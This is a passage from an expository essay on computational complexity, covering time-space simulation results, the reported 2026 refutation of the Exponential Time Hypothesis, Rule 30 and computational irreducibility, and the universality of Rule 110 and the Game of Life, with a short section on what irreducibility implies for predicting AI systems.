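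Some less artificial problems are provably hard because they can encode time-limited runs of programs. The proofs are reductions, like the proof of Rice's theorem. They show that a fast method for the problem would also predict every time-limited program quickly, which is impossible. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used such a proof to show that, for chess on boards of any size, finding out who wins takes exponential time in the worst case. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) describes another example. The input is k simple machines with fixed memory and one machine with a stack, and the question is whether they all accept some string. Solving it takes at least n^(ck) steps, for some constant c greater than zero.

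### Memory is cheaper than time

A program that takes t steps can write on up to t squares of tape. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that another program can always get the same result with only about √(t log t) squares. For a trillion steps, that is about 6.3 million squares, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier result for machines with several tapes needed about t/log t squares, or 25 billion. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* notes that the smaller bound had long been known for machines with only one writable tape.

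Williams's method divides the run into blocks, in this example about 158,000 of 6.3 million steps each. Each block depends on the results of a few earlier blocks. The method recomputes those results when it needs them instead of storing them, which in turn requires results from still earlier blocks. A naive version saves no memory, because the chain of unfinished calculations can be 158,000 blocks long, and storing 6.3 million squares for each block takes a trillion squares. Williams avoided this with a technique that James Cook and Ian Mertz had invented for evaluating trees of calculations. It adds each new result to what the memory already holds and later subtracts it, so all the unfinished calculations can share the same space.

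Saving this memory takes an enormous amount of time, because each level repeats the work of the levels below it several times. Even if the work only doubled at each of 158,000 levels, the number of steps would have about 48,000 digits. Williams's result therefore doesn't help anyone predict what a program will do before it does it, but it does help prove that problems are hard. If a problem needs a million squares of memory, any program that solves it must take at least tens of billions of steps, since a faster program could be made to run in less memory.

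In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model improved the bound for machines with a single tape. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of that model's results, lists a simulation of t steps whose memory grows as t to the power two fifths. For a trillion steps, that is about 63,000 squares, again ignoring constant factors.

Much less is known about programs that use random numbers. Once the random draws are fixed, Williams's result applies to the run. A harder task is to find, without using any randomness, the answer that a program gives for most of its possible draws. Ben Daniel (2026) shows in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* that about t/√(log t) squares are enough for this. For a trillion steps, that is about 160 billion squares, roughly a sixth of the number of steps.

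### From one run to every input

Someone who wants to know whether any input leads to harm has to consider many runs. An engineer can convert a program with a time limit and an n-bit input into a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) cites a standard result that a run of T steps becomes a circuit of about T log T gates. If the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the program does something harmful, the task is to find out whether any input makes it output 1, which is the circuit satisfiability problem.

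The obvious method tries the program on every possible input, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n input bits. At a million runs a second, 50 bits take 36 years and 100 bits take about 40 million billion years.

Most research has concentrated on a more restricted problem called 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with at most three variables, and the question is whether some way of setting the variables to true or false makes every clause true. Here there is an easy way to beat exhaustive search. Given the clause "x or y or z", a program can try three cases:

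- x is true.
- x is false and y is true.
- x and y are false and z is true.

These cases fix one, two and three variables respectively, and the program repeats the process on the remaining variables. The number of cases for n variables, T(n), is at most T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), which grows as 1.84ⁿ. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a better branching method from 1985 that takes about 1.62ⁿ steps. With 100 variables, this method is more than a billion times faster than trying every assignment, but its running time still grows exponentially.

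### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later researchers lowered the base further. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to this progress. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers then proved, in hundreds of papers, that other problems have no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true.

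The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a disproof by one of its models on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released another almost immediately. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, without human input. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether any exist.

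The new running time is 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), with an unspecified constant in the exponent. If we set that constant to 1, the exponent is 0.66n for 2^100 variables, 0.13n for 2^10,000 variables and 0.02n for 2^1,000,000 variables. The exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, as the disproof requires, but extremely slowly.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the slowness comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits and every node has a table of numbers. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible settings of the strings. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of easier sums, some of them subtracted, then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the merged network. Each extra level of merging divides the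 exponent by √2 but squares the number of nodes needed, so halving the exponent takes two more levels and raises the number of nodes to its fourth power.

As a result, the algorithms beat older methods only on impossibly large inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's main algorithm tries every possibility when there are fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A version in the paper's appendix does the same below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods from about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and lowers this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) with various improvements. Better engineering won't make this approach practical because, according to Majdoddin's analysis, no algorithm built on the same pattern of merging can beat the older methods below about 2^6,000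 variables.

In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) sees this as a sign that complexity theory has lost touch with practical computing. Recht points out that the theory counts a running time of n^1000 as efficient, even though nobody could use such an algorithm. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expects the new method to solve real formulas. But the hypothesis was a claim about very large n, and many theorems depended on it.

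### Why this doesn't help with large circuits

3-SAT is NP-complete, so every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including circuit satisfiability, can be translated into it. But the translation adds variables, so a faster method for 3-SAT may not give a faster way to search the inputs of any circuit.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which introduces a new variable for each gate's output. If a gate computes z as x OR y, three clauses force z to have the right value: "not x or z", "not y or z" and "x or y or not z". A final clause requires the circuit's output to be true.

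Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and a million gates. Trying every input takes 2^100 runs of a million gate operations each, or about 2^120 operations. The translated formula has about a million variables, so the new running time, with the constant again set to 1, is about 2^970,000 steps. Even for very large inputs, the new method can only be faster than trying every input if the number of gates stays roughly proportional to the number of input bits.

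Neural networks are far from that. A prompt of 50 characters has 400 bits, but one pass through a large language model takes billions of multiplications, each of which needs many gates. The disproof therefore makes no difference to anyone who wants to search all possible prompts.

Less extreme translations can also lose the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a network must be connected to one another. A natural way to express this requirement in clauses is to give each point a pointer to a neighbour. With n points, each pointer takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. The new method's exponent becomes about n·√(log n)·log log n, which is larger than n. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, for the same reason, the method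 gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a list of cities.

No one has found a comparable improvement for formulas whose clauses can be any length, either. Brunner and colleagues say it is still unknown whether any algorithm can solve all of these in 2^(cn) steps for some constant c below 1, even allowing extra time in proportion to a fixed power of the number of clauses.

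### What a conjecture is worth

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of three widely believed conjectures that were disproved within about a month. Another concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers believed that no algorithm could solve it in fewer than n² steps, apart from small factors, until Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The third concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent in the number of steps dropped from 3 to 2.9995.

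In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes written two years earlier on why people believed these conjectures. The reasons were that many researchers had looked for faster algorithms without success, and that the conjectures seemed true. Gasarch had a further reason to believe that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, since one would make tens of thousands of other problems easy too.

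The conjectures failed by a small margin. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n², before counting the new algorithm's larger constant factors. Years of failed attempts were poor evidence that no improvement was possible, but they may still be decent evidence that no large improvement is. Similarly, a tiny, useless saving could disprove the claim that a program like Collatz has no shortcut at all, so it is more cautious to claim only that there is no shortcut above a stated size.

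Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the lost hypothesis with an older, weaker one that Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It says that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or with any other power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms don't come close to violating it, because the exponent in their running time, n·log log n/√(log n), eventually outgrows n^0.99. Most of the old results still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. It too is only a conjecture, and the paper lists weaker ones to use if it is refuted.

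By contrast, no algorithm can overturn the time hierarchy theorem, because it doesn't rest on any unproven hypothesis. But such theorems are rare. For functions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* notes that nobody has proved that circuit size must grow faster than linearly with input size.

### P versus NP

P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group of 300.

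If the two classes are equal, a polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether some input makes a given circuit output 1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that they differ. Its failure doesn't show that they are equal, because the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time.

As of December 3, 2026, whether P equals NP was an open question, and experts disagreed about how long it would stay open. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", mainly because AI systems have begun to prove that some problems have no fast algorithm, as well as finding new algorithms for others. On November 24, for example, OpenAI released a proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows essentially as n^2.25 and no slower. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound like this to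 be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP itself.

Fortnow also believes that P and NP differ, but doesn't expect to live to see a proof. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow argues that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every setting of a neural network's weights, and that nobody has a good approach to this. After the events of autumn 2026, it seems hard to be very confident about what AI won't prove in the next few decades.

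Whether P equals NP could matter less in practice than it sounds. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. If P and NP differ, existing programs for solving satisfiability problems may still work well on the formulas people care about, because the question concerns only the worst case.

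## Rule 30 and the claim of computational irreducibility

The time hierarchy theorem proves that some programs have no large shortcut, but the program in its proof is contrived for that purpose. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that programs without shortcuts are common, even among the simplest ones. The standard example is Rule 30, a rule for colouring rows of squares that can be stated in one line. Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but no one has proved it.

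### Two rules worked by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, endless in both directions, in which every cell is black (1) or white (0). A fixed rule turns each row into the next. The colour of a new cell depends only on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. These three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading each rule's eight colours as a binary number.

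| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In words, Rule 30 takes the colour of the upper-left cell and flips it if at least one of the other two cells is black. These are its first rows from a single black cell:

```
row 0          1
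row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of row 2 has three black cells above it, so the upper-left black is reversed and the cell is white. The middle cell of row 3 has black, white, white above it, so the upper-left black is kept and the cell is black. Read downwards, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Over hundreds of rows, regular stripes form along the left edge, but most of the pattern looks random.

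Rule 90 is simpler. A new cell is black if exactly one of the upper-left and upper-right cells is black, so each cell is the sum of those two cells, with even sums counted as white. Pascal's triangle grows by the same additions, so the black cells mark its odd entries. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for the cell x places to the right of the centre in row t. The cell is white if t + x is odd. Otherwise, it is black exactly when the binomial coefficient "t choose j", the number of ways to pick j things out of t, is odd, where j = (t + x)/2.

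This is easy to check with a nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas, by which "t choose j" is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where j has one. For row 1,000 and x = 552, j is 776. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 776 is 1100001000. 1,000 has a 1 in every place where 776 does, so the cell is black. For x = 554, j is 777, whose last binary digit is 1 while that of 1,000 is 0, so the cell is white. Running the rule to row 1,000 takes about a million cell updates, while this test takes ten digit comparisons.

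The two rules look about equally simple, but Rule 30's formula contains a product. If p, q and r are the three cells above, the new cell is p + q + r + qr, with even totals counted as white. Without the qr term, the formula gives Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's.

### Where the claim comes from

Wolfram gave a general argument for computational irreducibility in a 1985 paper, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. To predict a physical system faster than it evolves, a computer would have to be more sophisticated than the system. But a computer is itself a physical system, and many other physical systems may be able to do any computation it can. If so, no computer can in general predict those systems faster than they evolve. The paper uses cellular automata as examples and suggests that irreducible behaviour is common in physics, but does not prove it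 for any particular physical system.

Wolfram's 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, goes further with the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs a computation of equivalent sophistication. A brain trying to predict Rule 30 would then have no systematic advantage over it. The evidence is a large survey of simple programs, many of which turned out to behave in complicated ways, and a proof that one of the 256 elementary rules, Rule 110, is universal. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) adds the winning proof from a 2007 contest, which showed that a very small Turing machine is universal.

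This evidence supports a weaker claim than irreducibility. As Wolfram acknowledges, a proof that a system is universal shows only that it can carry out any computation given the right starting state. It doesn't establish anything about a particular starting state, or about how long a particular result takes to compute. The time hierarchy theorem does imply that no method can greatly speed up a universal machine on every program it might run. But this doesn't yet apply to Rule 30, because nobody has proved it universal. The proof that Rule 110 is universal builds a computer out of separate moving structures in its pattern, and Rule 30 has no obvious structures of this kind.

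Complicated behaviour is also a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists. Wolfram gives the example of the powers of 3 written in base 6, one under another, whose digits form a cellular automaton with an irregular-looking pattern. The millionth power can be reached in 25 multiplications instead of about a million, by squaring repeatedly to get 3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and so on, then multiplying some of these together.

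### Making the claim precise

Requiring every program that computes row n to produce the exact earlier rows is too strict a test of whether Rule 30 is irreducible. A program could store every row with black and white swapped, then swap the colors back in row n. It would never produce the actual earlier rows, yet it's plainly no shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye raise a general version of this objection in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011).

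If we instead required only that no program reach row n faster, a program might still take just as long while doing something unrelated to the earlier rows. The digits of π illustrate the difference between these requirements. Until the 1990s people assumed that finding the nth digit meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them, although Wolfram notes that it still takes at least on the order of n steps. Zwirn and Delahaye also reject definitions based on how complicated each state is, because a yes-or-no answer is simple however long it takes to find.

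Their own definition compares programs with the fastest one that writes out every row in order up to row n, which takes T(n) steps, or T(n)/n per row on average. Another program "approximates" this one if it also produces one piece of data per row, in order, and a fixed converter can turn each piece into the actual row in far fewer than T(n)/n steps. "Far fewer" means that the ratio of the converter's steps to T(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The automaton is irreducible if every program that correctly computes row n for all n approximates the fastest row-by-row program in this sense.

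From this they prove that no program can beat the benchmark by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes row n of an irreducible automaton produces, by definition, data for every earlier row. If we insert the converter after each piece of data, we get a new program that writes out all the rows, and the conversions add only a negligible fraction of T(n). The benchmark is the fastest program that writes out all the rows, so the new program can't be faster than the benchmark, and the original can't be significantly faster either.

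As written, the definition seems too strict for the automata it was meant to cover. If T(n) grows as n², the converter must take far fewer than n steps. But swapping the colours in a row of 2n+1 cells takes more than n steps, so even the program that stores negatives doesn't count as an approximation. Rule 30 would then fail to be irreducible for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the definitions to make them more robust.

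The 2011 paper lists candidates for irreducibility, including Rule 30, the factorials, the nth prime and the powers of 2 written in base 10. The three number sequences don't belong on the list, because each has a shortcut. Repeated squaring gets to the nth power of 2 much faster than writing out all the earlier powers, and Zwirn makes a similar point about the powers of 3. A program can multiply the numbers in a factorial in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which with fast methods for multiplying long numbers takes far less time than writing out every factorial in turn. Mathematicians can count the primes below a given number without listing them, which leads to the nth prime much sooner than going through the earlier ones. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30, so it remains a candidate.

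### Weak emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for features of a whole that seem to go beyond its parts, such as the shape of a flock of birds. In 1997 Mark Bedau proposed a version called weak emergence, which requires no new forces. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulating the system. If Rule 30 is irreducible, many features of its later rows are weakly emergent.

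One complaint is that this definition is about human ignorance. Bedau answers that whether a shortcut exists doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it. That seems right, but it also means that nobody can currently prove that the exact pattern of Rule 30 is weakly emergent. Paul Hovda argued in 2008 that weak emergence should come in degrees, according to how much simulation a fact requires. Degrees would suit Rule 30 better, since a method that saves a tenth of the work would hardly change the nature of the pattern.

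A more damaging criticism is that Bedau's definition picks out the wrong features. The numbers of black cells in successive rows of Rule 30 are 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12, 7 and so on. If no formula gives these exact counts, they are weakly emergent. According to MathWorld, the count in row n stays very close to n. People usually have this sort of large-scale regularity in mind when they talk about emergence, and we can use it to estimate the count in row 1,000 without simulating anything. Under the definition, a large-scale law has a weaker claim to be emergent the more useful it is for prediction.

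Understanding a process doesn't require being able to predict its outcome. We know exactly how Rule 30 works, and can explain why it has certain regularities, even though we can't predict its centre column. Zwirn and Delahaye use too strict a definition, in which understanding means being able to predict or at least anticipate the outcome. They therefore suggest that nobody can understand consciousness if the process leading from neurons to consciousness is irreducible.

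### Three questions about one column

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column that grows from a single black cell:

- Does the column ever start repeating?
- Are black and white equally common in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps?

Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on an informal research project's website, lists all three as open in October 2026.

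Wolfram's team has computed the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column. They don't settle into a repeating pattern, and 500,025,038 of them are black. A billion fair coin flips would land within about 32,000 of an even split 95% of the time, so an excess of 25,038 is unremarkable. Every possible sequence of up to 22 black and white cells appears within the first 59 million cells. Wolfram has also run many statistical tests and found no departure from randomness, and for years Mathematica used a finite version of Rule 30 to generate random numbers.

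None of this rules out a later change. Wolfram found another automaton, with four colours, whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps the same colour for at least a million. The ordered region along Rule 30's left edge could in principle spread across the centre, although its boundary moves steadily away from the centre over the first 100,000 rows.

The question about equal colours has an easy answer if we start from a random row instead of a single black cell. Changing the upper-left cell always changes the new cell. Changing the cell t places to the left of the centre in row 0 therefore always changes the centre cell in row t, whatever the other cells are. This pairs each starting row that leads to black with one that leads to white, so the probability of black is exactly one half. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026)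 states this result and stresses that it doesn't carry over to the single black cell. The paper's own proof uses a lemma that fails when two cells are correlated, but the pairing argument doesn't need that lemma. We can therefore find the exact average over all starting rows without running the program, but this doesn't give us the long-run average for the single black cell, which is the case the prize is for.

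The third prize question, whether the centre cell of row n can be computed in fewer than n steps, comes closest to irreducibility but sets a low threshold. Row n has 2n+1 cells, so computing every row up to it takes about n² updates. Skipping the cells too far away to affect the centre cell leaves about n²/2. A method that took n^1.5 steps would find the billionth cell over ten thousand times faster than running the rule, and would refute most people's idea of irreducibility, but the prize question would remain open. A proof that at least n steps are necessary wouldn't establish irreducibility, because there could still be a method that takes far fewer than n² steps.

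*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) gives a slightly faster way to simulate any one-dimensional automaton, computing row n in about n²/log n steps. The program first builds a table of what every possible block of 2k+1 cells becomes after k rows, then uses it to jump k rows at a time. The weakness is the table's size. A table for jumps of 27 rows has 2⁵⁵ entries and fills 4.5 petabytes, and Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a program using it would take about 60 years to overtake an ordinary, well-written simulation. Angeltveit's tables for the Collatz program work in much the same way and have the same weakness.

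Their analysis treats looking up an entry in a huge table as a single step. A Turing machine can't do that, so the result doesn't directly contradict Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem. Wolfram also expected that the work could be reduced somewhat below n², and he regards Rule 30 as irreducible if the work can't be reduced significantly.

### What the 2026 papers prove

Most progress on whether the centre column repeats relies on computing Rule 30 sideways, from right to left. Each new cell has either the same colour as the cell to its upper left or the opposite colour, depending on the other two cells above it, so the new cell and those two determine the upper-left one. Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the next column to the left, and then the one after that.

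In 1986 Erica Jen used this to prove that two columns can't both end up repeating. Suppose two neighbouring columns repeat every p rows from row T onwards. Then so does every column to their left. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than p rows after row T, because the pattern hasn't reached it yet. If that column repeated every p rows, it would stay white forever, but the left edge of the pattern is always black and eventually reaches it. So at most one column can end up repeating, though Jen's argument doesn't rule out that it's the centre one.

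*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition, a column that ends up all black or all white, for any run that starts from a finite, non-empty set of black cells. Suppose a column is white from some row onwards. If the nearest black cell to its right in that row is m places away, the sideways rule forces the cell m places to its left to be black, along with every cell further left at an odd distance from the column. That would make infinitely many black cells, but the row contains only finitely many. If there are no black cells to the right, the whole row must be white, and Rule 30 never reaches a blank row from a non-blank one. A column can't stay black either, as Jen had already shown, because the column to its left would then have to stay white.

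Condrey's result also shows that, starting from row T, the centre column can keep one colour for at most T + 2 rows. This limit is far above what people observe. At row one million, it allows a run of about a million cells of the same colour, while the longest run in a million coin flips is usually about 20. The next case, whether the column can end up alternating between black and white, is still open.

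Other research studies the diagonals, the lines of cells parallel to an edge of the pattern. The right edge is always black. The diagonal one place in from it alternates between black and white. The diagonal three places in repeats the sequence white, white, black, black, so its cell in row 1,000,000 must be white. Parts of Rule 30's pattern are therefore as easy to predict as Rule 90.

Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proves that the periods of Rule 30's diagonals grow without limit. The mth diagonal from the right edge takes at least m/2 rows to repeat. The longest period among the first m diagonals from the left edge also grows, but the proven minimum is only about half the logarithm of m. The actual periods soon become much longer than these minimums. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, the 54th diagonal from the right repeats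 only every 4,194,304 rows.

This doesn't settle anything about the centre column, because the centre cell of row t lies t places in from either edge, so the column crosses each diagonal only once and moves on to deeper ones. A formula for any one diagonal is quick to evaluate, but that doesn't matter much either. As Nersissian explains in the other paper, constructing the formula takes additional computation, and nobody has shown either that this can be small for the centre cells or that it must be large.

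Nersissian's paper on diagonal periods also tests for one kind of shortcut. A finite automaton (here, a machine with a fixed number of internal states) reads the binary digits of n one by one, changes state with each digit, and outputs a colour that depends only on its final state. A machine with two states can compute whether the binary digits of n contain an odd or even number of 1s, which gives a sequence that never repeats but is easy to predict. If a finite automaton generated the centre column, it would find the nth cell in about log n steps, and the answer to the third prize question would be no.

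Nersissian proves that any machine of this kind that reads the lowest digit first needs at least 8,191 states. Nersissian groups the cells by the last few binary digits of their row numbers. For example, row numbers ending in 01 form one group, and those ending in 011 form another. Endings of zero to 12 digits give 8,191 groups. If two endings left the machine in the same state, it would have to output the same sequence of colours for both groups. A computer check of the first 131,072 cells found that no two groups have the same sequence, so each ending needs its own state.

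The proof does not exclude a machine with a million states, which would still be an excellent shortcut. A program could also find the nth cell quickly without being a finite automaton. Nersissian ran a similar, smaller count on a sequence of simulated coin flips and got the same numbers as for the centre column. This result is consistent with the column having no pattern, but a finite stretch of a sequence with a deeper pattern could also give those numbers.

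### What Wolfram infers about AI

In two 2023 essays, one on how ChatGPT works and one on whether AI will take people's jobs, Wolfram applied irreducibility to AI. He argued that an AI that makes full use of computation will perform irreducible computations, so people can't foresee everything it will do, and no rules written in advance can exclude every unwelcome surprise. People could insist on predictable systems, but these would lose much of the power that makes computation useful.

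Part of the claim of computational irreducibility is persuasive even without a proof that anything is irreducible. We know every detail of Rule 30, but nobody knows how to find the colour of the trillionth cell in its centre column without an enormous calculation. We may likewise know every weight in a neural network and still know little about what the network will do.

The argument from Rule 30 is weaker when applied to trained systems. Nobody designed Rule 30 to behave regularly, whereas developers train a network until its outputs fit the regularities in its data. Wolfram tried to train a neural network to predict the centre column and failed. If that is typical, training mostly finds patterns that allow a shortcut. Wolfram makes a similar point in the ChatGPT essay, that the more irreducible a system's computations are, the harder it is to train. A model's success at predicting text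 is then evidence of how regular text is, and doesn't suggest that the model resembles Rule 30. However, an AI agent can write and run any program, including Rule 30, so if irreducible programs exist, an agent can do things whose exact outcome nobody can work out faster than by running the program.

Even if a program is irreducible, it may be possible to rule out a particular kind of surprise. Condrey's theorem does this for Rule 30, excluding one kind of behaviour for all time and for every finite start, and the proof didn't require predicting the pattern. But whether the centre column ever repeats is just as easy to ask, and it has remained unsolved for about 40 years. We can't tell from irreducibility alone whether a given question about an AI can be settled by a proof like Condrey's or will be as hard as the one about the centre column.

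The trade-off between predictability and capability is close to a truism for exact outputs. If another way to get everything a program produces took much less computation, people would use it instead. The trade-off doesn't hold for properties of those outputs. A sorting program is useful because we don't know the sorted list beforehand, yet we can prove that the list will be in order. An encryption program produces text that looks as random as Rule 30's output, but its designers can guarantee that the right key will recover the message.

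Making AI agents predictable probably does reduce the useful work they can do. For instance, an agent without permission to delete files can't clear a full disk. Developers can measure how much useful work such limits prevent. The amount may well differ from one limit to the next, but it doesn't depend on whether Rule 30 has a fast formula.

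## Rule 110 and the Game of Life

Unlike Rule 30, Rule 110 is known to be universal, meaning it can carry out any computation if it starts in the right state. The Game of Life, a rule for a two-dimensional grid, is also universal. Yet for many other starting states, we can work out what these rules will do after an astronomical number of steps without simulating them.

### How Rule 110 computes

In Rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells keep their colour. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal. Matthew Cook published a proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* in 2004, ten years after working out the construction as Wolfram's assistant.

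Cook's proof translates a Turing machine into Rule 110 in several stages. The first stage is a tag system, which repeatedly rewrites a string of symbols. At each step, it adds a word determined by the first symbol to the end of the string and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) mentions a tag system by Liesbeth De Mol that runs the Collatz program. It deletes two symbols at each step and has three rules: A adds CY, C adds A, and Y adds AAA. The number 3 is written AAA, and the string then becomes ACY, YCY, YAAA and AAAAA. The five As are the result of tripling 3, adding 1 and halving.

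The next stage is a cyclic tag system, which uses only the symbols Y and N and goes through a fixed list of words in rotation. At each step it deletes the first symbol. If that symbol was Y, it adds the current word at the end, and if it was N, it adds nothing. *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, a 2025 paper on Rule 110 and related systems, illustrates this with the words YYY and N and the starting string Y. The string becomes YYY, YYN, YNYYY, NYYYN, YYYN and so on. (The actual construction needs words whose lengths are multiples of six, so Cook puts five extra Ns after every symbol.)

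Rule 110 can imitate this because it has a stable background, the sequence 00010011011111 repeated endlessly, which returns to the same position every seven rows. Small disturbances called gliders can travel through the background without losing their shape. One kind stays in place, another moves two cells right every three rows, and a third moves eight cells left every thirty rows.

In Cook's construction, groups of stationary gliders in the middle represent the string. An endless series of gliders arriving from the right represents the list of words, with a separator in front of each word. When a separator hits the first symbol of the string, the collision destroys the symbol and creates a new group of gliders. If the symbol was N, this group deletes the word behind the separator. If it was Y, the group turns the word into moving symbols, which pass straight through the rest of the string.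 Gliders arriving from the left then stop these symbols, which become the new end of the string.

All of this depends on exact spacing, because the starting distance between two gliders determines whether they pass through each other, merge or produce something useless. Cook arranges the starting row so that the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine halts. Therefore, no program can determine, for every starting row of this kind, whether Rule 110 will ever produce that sequence. The proof needs a row that repeats endlessly on both sides, so it doesn't cover rows with finitely many black cells.

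### Gliders in the Game of Life

John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. Each cell of a square grid is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next generation if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Life's best-known glider consists of five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four generations. Bill Gosper found a "gun" that fires a new glider every 30 generations.

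A stream of gliders can represent binary digits, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. A gun can act as a NOT gate by firing a steady stream of gliders across the path of an input stream, timed so that any two gliders that meet destroy each other. The gun's gliders get through only where the input has a gap, so the outgoing stream has a 1 for every 0 in the input and a 0 for every 1. Similar arrangements make AND and OR gates, and other patterns can store information. According to Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's 2002 book, an outline proof that Life is universal existed in the 1970s. Paul Rendell later built a complete Turing machine in Life. These constructions start with finitely many live cells, and they imply that no program can determine for every finite pattern whether it will eventually die out.

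### Could a parallel computer predict Rule 110 quickly?

Cook's proof shows that some questions about Rule 110's behavior over unlimited time are undecidable. Theyssier (2021) points out in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* that the proof did not show how hard it is to predict a given number of rows. The tag system in the proof stored the Turing machine's tape as a number in unary, with one symbol for each unit, like the As above. A tape of 50 binary squares could therefore take over a million billion symbols. Rule 110 seemed to run exponentially slower than the machine it simulated, so its first million rows might still have been easy to predict.

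*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) removed this slowdown. The number had to be written in single strokes because a tag system can't easily detect which symbols are next to each other. Neary and Woods's method finds a symbol's neighbour by ruling out every second remaining candidate in each round, so about 20 rounds are enough for a string of a million symbols. The bounds in *Small weakly universal Turing machines*, a 2007 paper on machines that run Rule 110, imply that Rule 110 can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in about t² log t rows.

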